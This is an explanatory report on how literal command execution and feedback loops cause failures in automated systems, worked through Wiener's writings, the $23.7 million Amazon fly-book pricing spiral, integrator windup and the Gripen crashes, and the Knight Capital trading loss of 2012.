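# Literal obedience and feedback loops in automated systems

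## What literal obedience is, and how a loop amplifies a command

Literal obedience in an automated system means carrying out a command exactly as written, without checking whether the result serves the command's purpose. This is usually harmless, and it is often why people use the machine. It does damage when the command leaves out something its author took for granted. The damage can be far greater when the machine's output feeds back into its input, because a small instruction may then have a very large effect. Accidents of this kind have happened in flight controls, stock trading and computer networks, and they now happen with AI agents, which combine a language model with software tools and take actions as well as producing text.

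In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, Norbert Wiener warned that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, when criticism is no longer useful (Wiener, 1960). He compared this to a driver whose senses and reflexes stop the car only after it has hit the wall. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He was arguing against a reassuring belief of the time, that people can always step in and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in. He accepted that they can in theory, but doubted that they would always understand the machine soon enough to do so in practice.

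The argument rests on three stories. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy whose master is away makes a broom carry water, and the broom keeps carrying it until he nearly drowns. In the second story, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity and makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works reports that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

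The fable, the hypothetical factory and the horror story describe two different failures. The broom and the factory do a reasonable thing for too long, while the paw delivers the right sum once, but in a way no parent would have accepted. None of these stories is evidence that real machines fail in these ways.

Wiener wrote that "human action is a feedback action", meaning that a person in control of something acts, observes the result and adjusts. The power to act is no use without the observation. He compared acting without feedback to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the brain gets no signal of where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. The factory owner is in much the same state. He could have shut down the line on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that he should.

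Wiener attributed much of the danger to machines working faster than the people who are supposed to watch them. He added that trouble arises whenever two controllers with very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. The bottle factory shows why he needed that qualification, because a bottling line is not especially fast, but the owner's information was slow. The danger depends on how much the machine does between one useful report to its operator (the person who commands or supervises it) and the next. This assumes that the operator is paying attention, an assumption psychologists have since tested in experiments.

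Four years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener turned the stories into a general claim. He observed that magic in such tales is "singularly literal-minded" and grants what people ask for, not what they should have asked for or what they meant. He expected the same of automation, especially of machines that learn. If a general staff programs a machine to win a war game, the machine will pursue victory as the rules define it, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory includes survival.

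The book also explains why careless wishes usually do no harm. Ordinarily "the feedback goes through us". People pursuing a goal compare each intermediate result with what they expected, and turn back if the two differ. That protection disappears when designers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until the end. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car controlled by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

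David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people work with automation, took up the idea decades later. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) gave the name "Norbert's Contrast" to the observation that artificial agents are literal-minded and disconnected from the world, whereas people are sensitive to context and have a stake in what happens. His slides *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015) define a literal-minded machine more precisely, as one that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. When the two differ, the machine does what is right for the situation in its model, and the people around it have to correct for the mismatch. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) argue that the risk grows as organisations give such systems more authority.

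Woods presents his definition as a descendant of Wiener's, but Wiener's concerns a mismatch between the command and the purpose, while Woods's concerns one between the machine's model and the facts. A household thermostat can have either problem. If someone types 30 degrees when they meant 20, the heating follows the command and overheats the house. If someone sets 20 correctly but mounts the sensor beside an open window, the house overheats because the sensor reads too low. In both cases, an engineer who examined the thermostat afterwards would find nothing broken. Woods lists "System performed as designed", which is often true, among developers' standard replies after an accident.

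### Commands, loops and gain

In this report, a command is any instruction that a system acts on, whether it is a typed or spoken order, a control input such as a push on a pilot's stick, a target value, or a rule that a designer set in advance. Literal execution means carrying out a command as worded, without checking it against its purpose. The alternative, interpretation, means acting on an estimate of what the person giving the command wanted, which may differ from what they said. A human servant told to "fill the water butt" interprets the command without noticing and stops at the brim. Interpretation has its own dangers because the estimate can be wrong, and Wiener doubted that complete intelligence and complete subservience could go together.

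The servant who stops at the brim is applying a stop condition, a test for whether a system has fulfilled its command or must abandon the attempt. The sorcerer's broom had a kind of stop condition, an incantation that the apprentice did not know.

Some machines work open loop, meaning they receive no information about the effect of their actions. A simple toaster heats for the time on its dial, whether the bread is frozen, fresh or already burnt. In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the input it acts on next. In the standard example, a thermostat turns on the heating, which raises the temperature it measures a few minutes later, and the higher reading causes it to reduce the heating. Engineers install most feedback loops for this kind of correction. But a loop can also push a quantity further in the direction it is already moving. When a microphone is in front of its own loudspeaker,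 it picks up a faint sound, the amplifier strengthens it, and the microphone picks up the stronger sound, which quickly builds to a howl.

Which of these happens depends on the loop gain, g, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied in one trip round the loop. A disturbance of size d has size d × gⁿ after n trips. Over seven trips, a disturbance of 100 falls below 1 if the gain is 0.5 and grows past 1,700 if the gain is 1.5. At a gain of exactly 1, it stays the same size. Real loops have delays and limits that complicate this picture, but the threshold at 1 is what matters here. When a loop runs through several devices in turn, its gain is the product of their separate factors, so the loop can amplify a disturbance even if every device's factor looks moderate and one of them is below 1.

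### Two routes to excess

An automated system can therefore overshoot its purpose in two ways. One is by lacking a stop condition, as with the broom and the bottle factory, whose output piles up at a steady rate. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day, each week the owner doesn't know adds 70,000 bottles, whether in the first month or the sixth.

The other way is to sit in a loop with a gain above 1, where the effect of a delay grows over time. Suppose the gain is 1.27 and each pass through the loop takes a day. In seven days the quantity grows more than fivefold. Early on that may mean a rise from 10 to 53, which nobody would remark on. Later, the same week of delay turns ten million into fifty-three million. An operator who checks at regular intervals and sees nothing alarming may have very little time left.

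The remedies also differ, since reducing the gain below 1 fixes the loop but does nothing for the bottle factory. A stop condition can end either kind of excess if it tests the quantity that is growing. This requirement is easy to overlook because a device inside a loop may complete its command and stop correctly on every trip, then start again when its changed input comes back around.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

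In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs produced an unusually clear example. A researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Eisen recounted in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that fifteen used copies were on offer from $35.54 and two new copies from $1,730,045.91.

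Eisen thought it was a joke until he reloaded the page the next day and found that both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million. He began recording the prices and found a pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one, and the cycle repeated.

Each rule makes commercial sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy in stock and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Such rules are routine. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers can use software to stay, say, $1 below their rivals at all times. Bordeebook's rule looks odder, since it guarantees the higher price. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin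 because it would have to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in. It had many more customer ratings than profnath, over 125,000 in the previous year against some 8,000, and could hope that a few buyers would pay extra for a seller they trusted. Neither seller answered reporters' questions, and these motives remain Eisen's guess, though the arithmetic does not depend on them.

If only one of the programs had been running, its price would have settled in a single step, because the rival's price would not have responded and there would have been no loop. If bordeebook had fixed its price by hand at $40, profnath's program would have set $39.93 and left it there. If profnath had fixed its price at $40, bordeebook's program would have set $50.82, enough to buy profnath's copy and keep more than $10 before costs.

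With both programs running, each one's output became the other's input. One full cycle multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Profnath's factor alone would have lowered the price slightly, but it was far too weak to offset bordeebook's. Given profnath's rule, the loop gain would have stayed below 1 only if bordeebook's markup had been under about 0.17%, which is too small a margin for a seller who must first buy the book.

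Readers can check the gain against the prices on the page. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the price of the more expensive copy when it was first seen, and Eisen recorded two later prices. The other figures below follow from the two rules.

| Cycles since the first sighting | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,045.91 (observed) | $2,198,177.95 (observed) |
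| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3,536,675.57 (observed) |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 8 | $11.59 million | $14.73 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23,698,655.93 (observed) |

Few accidents with automated systems can be reconstructed as exactly as this one. Ten cycles, each multiplying the price by 1.268, take the first price to within a hundred dollars of the last. Ten cycles also match the dates, since CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April.

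Nobody recorded the price at which the rise began. If the new copies had started near the price of the cheapest used one, $35.54, they would have reached $23.7 million after about 56 cycles, or eight weeks at one cycle a day. For the first two weeks the price would have stayed under $1,000, which is high for an out-of-print textbook but not absurd. After four weeks it would have been about $27,700. Nearly all of the increase in dollars would have come in the last two weeks, although the two programs were doing exactly what they had done on the first day.

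The multipliers made this possible. If the sellers had used fixed amounts, with profnath pricing $1 below its rival and bordeebook $10 above, each cycle would have added $9 and the loop gain would have been exactly 1. The price would still have risen without limit, because there was no stop condition, but it would have taken more than seven thousand years of daily cycles to reach the same peak.

Both of the mismatches described earlier are present. The sellers wanted to make money on a book, but their commands specified only a ratio to somebody else's price. The rules also used the rival's price as an indicator of what the book would sell for, although after a few cycles that price mostly reflected the program's own last change. Nothing in the pattern suggests that either program took account of sales. The programs ran open loop with respect to making money, and their only feedback came from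 prices they were inflating themselves.

As far as outsiders could tell, a person ended the rise. "Somebody ultimately noticed", Eisen wrote. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times as much. Bordeebook's program needed no repair, because the same rule that had raised its price to $23.7 million also lowered it.

Six days later CNN found the new book at $976.98, and Eisen thought the climb had resumed. It may have, but the old pair of rules does not account for that price, because eight cycles from $134.97 would give about $904 and nine about $1,147. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reported the next day that profnath had dropped out and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while another seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

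Eisen thought he could not have found the only such spiral. He was probably right, but a strange price alone is weak evidence of one. In December 2022, Language Log's *Book price puzzle* reported a book priced at $33,634.25 on Amazon that another site sold for $17.76. Readers suspected programs reacting to each other's prices, the post also raised the possibility of money laundering, and nobody settled the matter. Eisen could identify his loop because he watched it repeat for over a week.

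He was also lucky that the loop was slow. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, cites a 2016 study in which researchers at Northeastern University tracked more than 16,000 items on Amazon and found sellers' programs changing prices tens or even hundreds of times a day. At a hundred cycles a day, the climb from $35.54 to $23.7 million would take less than fourteen hours, and most of it could happen while the seller slept.

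A price ceiling would have stopped the rise, however fast the programs ran. Suppose bordeebook's program had set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's or $200, whichever was lower. Starting from $35.54, the price would have hit the ceiling in the eighth cycle. Profnath's program would then have set $199.66, bordeebook's would have set $200 again, and both prices would have stayed there. At the ceiling, a change in profnath's price no longer changes bordeebook's, so the loop gain drops to zero. A $200 ceiling in profnath's program alone would also have worked, leaving profnath's copy at $200 and bordeebook's at $254.12.

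Victor Rosenman, the head of the pricing-software company Feedvisor, told CNN that leaving out such limits was "a very basic mistake". He had some interest in thinking so, because he sells a managed alternative to rules that clients edit themselves, but the arithmetic supports him. He recommended floors as well as ceilings. Without a floor, two sellers who each undercut the other by 0.17% have a loop gain of about 0.997, and their prices fall towards zero, halving every 204 cycles.

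Wiener wrote in 1964 that a failsafe device is legitimate and useful against a particular danger that people understand, but has very little value against one that nobody has recognised. The gain of 1.268 came from the two programs together, so neither seller could have calculated it from its own rule alone. A price ceiling partly avoids this problem. A seller can set one with only a rough idea of what a book about flies is worth, even if it doesn't know that the rival uses a program.

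## Controllers that keep pushing at their limits: integrator windup and the Gripen crashes

Physical devices have built-in limits, unlike the booksellers' programs, which lacked the price ceiling they needed. A heater has a maximum power, a valve can open only so far, and the movable surfaces that steer an aircraft can turn only so fast. A device at its limit is saturated, meaning that stronger commands have no further effect.

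A limit on a device's output is useful when it stops a runaway loop, but saturation also breaks loops that correct errors. Åström and Murray (2020) point out in *Feedback Systems* that a system with a saturated device runs open loop, because the device stays at its limit whatever the sensor reads. The harm depends on what the controller does with commands that the device cannot carry out.

### A heater that stays on too long

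The simplest useful controller sets a heater's power in proportion to the error e, which is the target temperature minus the measured one. If the proportional gain Kp is 5, each degree of error adds 5% of full power. But the power falls to zero as the room reaches its target. If a building needs 50% power to stay warm on a cold day, the temperature will settle 10 degrees too low, because only an error of 10 degrees produces 50% power.

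Engineers cure this by adding a second term, which accumulates the error over time:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

Here u is the controller's output and the integral gain Ki sets how quickly past errors build up. If the building stays slightly too cold, the integral keeps growing until the error is gone, then holds steady at the 50% the building needs, without anyone having to work out that figure beforehand. Åström and Murray prove that if such a system settles, it settles with no error, since any remaining error would still be changing the integral. Proportional-integral controllers are widely used as a result. In a survey they cite of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, 94.4% of the controllers were of this type.

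The integral term is based on the premise that a persistent error calls for a larger command, which is false when the device is already at its maximum.

In this example, a heater has Kp = 5 and Ki = 0.5, and the error is 20 degrees for 100 seconds and then minus 10. Real temperatures change gradually, but fixed values keep the arithmetic simple. At first the proportional term is 5 × 20 = 100%, so the heater is already at full power and the integral can't add any more. The integral still grows by 0.5 × 20 = 10 percentage points a second, reaching 1,000% by the time the temperature passes the target. It then shrinks by only 5 points a second.

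| Seconds since passing the target | Proportional term | Integral term | Controller's output | Heater's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | 1,000% | 950% | 100% |
| 100 | −50% | 500% | 450% | 100% |
| 170 | −50% | 150% | 100% | 100% |
| 190 | −50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

For almost three minutes the heater runs at full power in a building that is already 10 degrees too warm. Engineers call this integrator windup. The formula has no term for the difference between the heat commanded and the heat delivered, so the 100 seconds the heater spent at its limit count as 100 seconds of commanding too little heat. In a real building the temperature would keep rising, which would shrink the integral faster but cause a larger overshoot.

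Åström and Murray simulate the same fault in a car's cruise control. The car slows down when it meets a 6-degree slope, which is steep enough to hold the throttle fully open. Twenty seconds later it is back at its set speed, but the accumulated command is still above the throttle's maximum, so the car accelerates well past that speed and takes about another 15 seconds to settle.

One standard remedy is conditional integration, or clamping. According to a University of Illinois lecture on motor control, this means stopping the integrator in certain situations when the output is at its limit. Usually the integrator stops if the error would push the output further past the limit. In the heater example, the integral would stay at zero, and the heater would switch off as soon as the error turned negative, because the output would then be −50%.

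The other remedy, back-calculation, leaves the integrator running but drains off the surplus. If I is the integral term, u the output that the controller calculates and a the output that the device actually delivers, then

dI/dt = Ki·e + Kaw·(a − u)

The anti-windup gain Kaw sets how fast the surplus drains. The extra term is zero below the limit, where a equals u, and negative above it, which pulls the integral down. With Kaw = 1, the integral in the heater example levels off at 10% instead of 1,000%, because the correction of 1 × (100 − 110) = −10 points a second then cancels the 10 points a second added by the error. When the error turns negative, the output is −40% and the heater again switches off at once. A higher Kaw drains the surplus faster, but Åström and Murray warn that measurement noise may then reset the integral when it should not.

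Both remedies supply the controller with how much of its command the device carried out. The software often calculates this from the device's rated limit instead of measuring it. If a worn valve stops at 60% open while the software assumes 100%, the integral can still wind up when the command is between those two values. The extra term is also useful when an operator takes manual control. Without it, the integral would keep accumulating while disconnected from the device, and the output might jump when the operator switched back to automatic. Åström and Murray replace *a* with the operator's setting, so that the controller's output follows it and the changeover is smooth.

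### An unstable aircraft and its limits

The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter built by Saab, crashed twice during its development, on 2 February 1989 and on 8 August 1993. The same test pilot was flying both times and survived. In both accidents, the pilot was part of the controller that kept pushing at a limit.

The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable. Its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, so if the nose rises, the lift increases and raises the nose further. Designers accept this instability because it reduces drag and makes an aircraft more agile, but a computer must continually move the control surfaces to keep the aircraft steady. Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, compared the task to balancing a stick on one's hand, which is harder with a shorter stick. He put the equivalent stick for the X-29, an American research aircraft, at one foot. Small disturbances grow about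 half as fast in the Gripen, which by his formula makes its stick about four feet long. They would still double roughly every quarter of a second without correction.

"Respect the Unstable", the 1989 lecture that Stein published in 2003, has a warning about such machines. With limited control, they can be stable only locally, that is, only for disturbances up to a certain size. In the simplest case a deviation x changes at the rate

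dx/dt = p·x − c

where p is the rate of divergence and c is the correction, which cannot exceed some maximum C. Once x is larger than C/p, it grows even under full correction. If p is 3 per second and the strongest correction is 30 degrees per second, the point of no return is at 10 degrees. A cleverer controller cannot move that point. It can only keep the aircraft away from it.

A limit on how fast the control surfaces can turn increases the danger, because full correction takes time. Stein simulated the X-29's controller with such a rate limit. The simulated aircraft responded in an orderly way to small commands. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than these made the aircraft diverge.

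### How a speed limit becomes a delay

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a rate limit affects a pilot's command. Suppose a control surface can turn at no more than 40 degrees per second. The pilot moves the stick steadily for a quarter of a second, then returns it to neutral over the next quarter second.

| Largest angle commanded | Largest angle reached | Delay in returning to neutral |
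|---|---|---|
| 10° | 10° | none |
| 20° | 13.3° | 0.17 seconds |
| 40° | 16° | 0.30 seconds |

The delay arises because a surface that has fallen behind keeps moving towards the old command after the pilot has started to reverse it. Commanding four times the angle yields only 60% more movement, and the movement comes later. The aircraft feels sluggish to the pilot, whose natural response is to move the stick further and faster, which increases the delay again.

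Delay can turn a correcting loop into an amplifying one. If each correction arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the direction of the swing it should have opposed, and with a loop gain above 1 the swings grow. Designers keep a reserve against this called the phase margin, measured in degrees of a 360-degree cycle. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), in *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft*, give 45 degrees, or one eighth of a cycle, as typical for a modern unstable fighter. In a one-second oscillation, that allows 0.125 seconds of extra delay. The delay from the 20-degree command in the table would exceed that.

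The result is a pilot-induced oscillation. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the Swedish accident investigation board's report on the Stockholm crash, explains that the aircraft responds in a way the pilot does not expect, the pilot corrects by reflex, and the corrections drive the oscillation. Although the term seems to blame the pilot, the pilot cannot stop the oscillation by an effort of will and has become, in the board's phrase, merely a machine element in the control system. The pilot can, however, let go of the stick, which takes the human out of the loop.

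### Two crashes

The 1989 crash happened during landing on one of the prototype's first test flights. The board found that the aircraft entered a growing and uncontrollable pitch oscillation in the last phase of the landing, as the Swedish newsletter Aerogrammet (1989) reported. The pilot's stick movements in pitch had exceeded the values the designers assumed when sizing the control system. Saab redesigned the control software. In his lecture that December, Stein cautioned that such improvements would "necessarily be limited", because a gentler controller also copes less well with disturbances.

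The second crash happened in central Stockholm, in front of the crowd at the city's Water Festival. The aircraft was the first production Gripen, which the air force had received two months earlier. The flight recorders survived, so Statens haverikommission could reconstruct the sequence of events in detail.

The pilot was coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 km/h and 270 metres, and moved the stick right to level the wings. He moved it about as far as in that morning's practice, but this time the stick started 2 degrees to the right, so it briefly reached the stop. The aircraft rolled faster than he expected and went past level. A software function meant to keep the control surfaces from reaching their maximum angles also activated. As a side effect, the nose did not drop when he commanded it to, and he pushed the stick further forward.

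He then corrected to the left and forward, and the surfaces began to move at their maximum speed. From there the delays grew. The aircraft rolled past level again, and he pulled the stick hard back before it reached 35 degrees of right bank with the nose 7 degrees below the horizon. Because of the delays, the stabilising software was commanding nose-up at the same moment, and the two commands added together. The nose rose faster than the surfaces could move to stop it. The pilot pushed the stick fully forward, to no effect, and the aircraft stalled. It had become uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after he began to leave the turn, and he ejected less than four seconds later. The wreck fell on the island of Långholmen. About 15 people reported injuries, most fairly minor, though one woman spent some three weeks in hospital with burns.

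The pilot had broken two of the display's limits. He flew the turn at an average angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air) of 21.7 degrees, when the limit was 20, and descended to 230 metres, when the minimum was 300. The angle of attack mattered because the automatic roll trim disconnected above 20 degrees, as designed, which was why he was holding the stick to the right. But simulations after the crash showed that the aircraft could stall in the same way at much lower angles of attack. The board concluded that every Gripen had the same flaw and needed only a trigger. It found that the control system had worked as designed, and attributed the crash to an imbalance that let the pilot give commands faster than the control surfaces could carry them out.

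The parallel with windup is close but not exact. A wound-up integral stores its surplus as a number in the controller, while a rate-limited surface accumulates a gap between its actual and commanded positions. In both cases, no information about the saturation reaches the source of the commands. The Gripen's stick moved freely against a spring, so the pilot could not feel the state of the surfaces through it. In older aircraft, a mechanical linkage let pilots feel this.

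The Gripen had a warning light and tone that came on when control surfaces had been moving at maximum speed for a certain time. The warning reached the pilot about two seconds after the first surface hit its limit, when the aircraft was already out of control. Engineers had deliberately added one second of that delay to all the warnings to reduce false alarms from certain sensors, without analysing how it would affect each warning. That spring, evaluation pilots had found this warning a nuisance in hard manoeuvres, including rolls at low speed. They noticed no loss of handling and recommended downgrading or removing it. Their experience fits Stein's simulation, in which little seems wrong until just before control is lost.

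Saab's engineers knew that the aircraft could stall like this, but judged the margin sufficient because pilots do not normally fly in a way that uses it up. The pilots' manual did not mention the problem. Statens haverikommission called the judgement reasonable, but thought that the existing data on rate limits should have prompted a deeper analysis. In one set of simulations, pilots had to work very hard to keep control once the wing surfaces were moving at maximum speed more than about 2% of the time. The simulator also understated how hard pilots push. On comparable landings, all three test pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in the air, with one pilot's stick activity measuring 7 instead of 24.

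### A limiter that turns back with the stick

Proposals after the crash included removing the delay from the warning and softening the aircraft's response. Saab's engineers also worked to reduce the delay in the control surfaces. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) describes software rate limiters that act on commands before they reach the hydraulics, so that the hydraulics do not hit their own limit. An ordinary software limiter would cause the same delay as a hydraulic one, but engineers can modify the software.

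Their modification resembles back-calculation. The software feeds the difference between the commanded and the permitted movement back into the command, so that the surface reverses almost as soon as the stick does. In an ideal version of the earlier example, the surface would reach 10 degrees, turn back with the stick and arrive at neutral on time, whether the pilot had commanded 10, 20 or 40 degrees. This reduces the deflection, which would otherwise have reached 16 degrees for the 40-degree command. If the pilot holds the stick still, the surface catches up with the commanded position.

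Stein reported in 2003 that the redesign after the Stockholm crash had succeeded. That is some evidence that the limiter worked, but Saab changed several things at once, so the success cannot be attributed to the limiter alone.

The modified limiter arguably interprets the pilot's command. When the pilot begins to bring the stick back from 20 degrees, the commanded deflection is still nearly 20 degrees and the surface has reached only 10. Literal execution would keep the surface moving up. The modified limiter moves it down, which makes sense only if a pilot who is easing the stick back wants less deflection now. That assumption can be wrong, and a pilot who relaxes the stick slightly but still needs all the available deflection will briefly get less.

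The limiter arguably doesn't interpret the pilot's command, because it makes no estimate of what the pilot is trying to do. Engineers decided in advance what reversing the stick should mean, and the software applies their rule identically in a display, a landing or a dogfight. Gripen pilots also never commanded surface angles directly. The stick's position represents a number of g in pitch and a rate of roll, and the software works out the angles. On this view, the limiter changes how the software executes a command without changing the command itself. This seems the better description, especially since the rule matters only near the limit. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) proposes a version for large aeroplanes that stays inactive while commands are small.

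Engineers at the French defence procurement agency went further. They told Statens haverikommission that a pilot's commands must never take the aircraft to its limits, and that the stabilising system must therefore sometimes ignore them, even if this reduces performance somewhat. Such a rule might have saved the aircraft over Stockholm. It also lets software overrule the pilot, as do some airliner systems that act on angle-of-attack readings, so its safety depends on accurate measurements.

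## Knight Capital, 2012: 212 orders and four million trades

A program that sends orders to stock exchanges has no physical limit comparable to the maximum speed of the Gripen's control surfaces. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, received 212 small orders from retail investors and made over 4 million trades in response. In about 45 minutes it cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

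### How the router lost its stop condition

The program was an order router called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's system passed it a "parent" order, such as a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares. The router then sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were available there. A router's stop condition is a comparison of two numbers, and it should send more child orders only while F, the number of shares bought so far, is less than Q, the size of the parent order.

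Power Peg, an old SMARS function, once had this stop condition. It counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function earlier in the router's sequence of operations so that another application could use it, but did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, which did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

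In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that used to switch Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code in stages from 27 July but missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

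The same flag was therefore two different commands. On seven servers "yes" activated the new code, which handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, events went as follows:

1. A parent order arrived with its flag set to "yes", which activated Power Peg.
2. Power Peg sent a child order to a trading venue.
3. The venue carried out the trade and reported it to Knight.
4. Another part of Knight's system registered when the parent order was complete, but did not pass this information to SMARS.
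5. Power Peg, with no count to check, sent another child order, and the cycle continued from step 3.

In effect, F stayed at zero however many shares Knight bought, so it was always less than Q. The router ran open loop, although Knight had the information it needed elsewhere in the firm. Even the heater with the wound-up integral had a temperature sensor that eventually switched it off, but Power Peg had no equivalent.

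George Michaels, a former technologist at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, worked out the fault almost at once. In WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, he guessed that the program was failing to register completed trades, and compared it to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which had no stop function. The comparison is good, although Power Peg did have a stop function until Knight moved it.

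### What 45 minutes of trading cost

The 4 million trades averaged about 19,000 per parent order. They involved 397 million shares in 154 companies, or roughly 100 shares per trade, so a single trade would have looked unremarkable. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

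Each parent order produced child orders in rapid succession, regardless of the results, much as the bottle factory kept making bottles. Unlike the booksellers' prices, the orders did not compound. The harm came from the speed, which averaged nearly 1,500 unwanted trades a second over 45 minutes.

Knight's orders were large enough to move prices against it. According to the SEC, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume in 75 of the stocks and contributed to price changes of over 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half the volume and the price changed by over 10%. Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that Knight had pushed up the prices of shares it was buying and then had to sell them for less. A loss of $460 million is about 7% of the two positions combined, which fits price changes of this size.

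Knight may also have lost money by buying and selling the same stock. The International Business Times described an analysis by Nanex, a market data company, of trading in the energy company Exelon. Nanex thought that Knight's program was buying at the higher quoted price and selling at the lower one, about 40 times a second, and losing the difference each time. The SEC's figures are consistent with this, because 212 parent orders in 154 stocks means that some stocks had more than one order. If one customer was buying Exelon and another was selling, Power Peg would have kept doing both.

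Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million, more than its revenue of $289 million for the previous quarter. In its October results, Knight Capital Group (2012) raised the figure to $461.1 million before tax. The share price fell 32% on the day of the accident and 63% the next day. The firm survived on emergency financing and merged with GETCO, another trading firm, in July 2013.

### Warnings and a limit that stopped nothing

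Knight's own systems produced evidence of the fault well before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent orders for pre-market trading, and from about 8:01 these orders caused an internal system to send e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight employees received 97 of these e-mails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The SEC called them a potential opportunity to fix the problem before the market opened. That seems fair, although a reader would have needed to remember what Power Peg was and to wonder why a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors.

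After the opening, evidence of the malfunction was in what Knight called the 33 Account, where its systems put shares from any trade they could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. The account's balance was a rough measure of how far the router had exceeded its orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but by the end the unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. At the morning's average rate, they would have passed the limit in under a second, and even at a hundredth of that rate, in less than a minute and a half.

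But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened, generated no alerts and did not display the limits, so its users had to remember them. When volume was high, it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where this one came from.

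### The repair that spread the fault

The New York Stock Exchange's chief executive told investors that the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown?* that the trading still went on for more than half an hour. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology staff, who looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders.

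At some point the staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. The trouble had started on the new software's first day, and going back to the previous version is a common remedy. But the new code had been working correctly. Incoming orders still had their flags set to "yes", and without the new code, those flags activated Power Peg on the seven servers too.

Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared trading volume on the exchange that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher in the third. The difference peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater, and had nearly disappeared by 10:15. The rise is consistent with the fault spreading to more servers, but the SEC did not say when Knight removed the code, and an increase in customer orders could have produced the same pattern.

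Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders no matter which server was at fault or why. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to do so. Other traders were baffled that nobody had used an off switch, and such switches dominated an SEC meeting with the industry that October. According to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012), one proposal was for exchanges to suspend any firm that made more than a set number of trades in a given period. Another was to give each firm a separate connection for cancelling its own orders.

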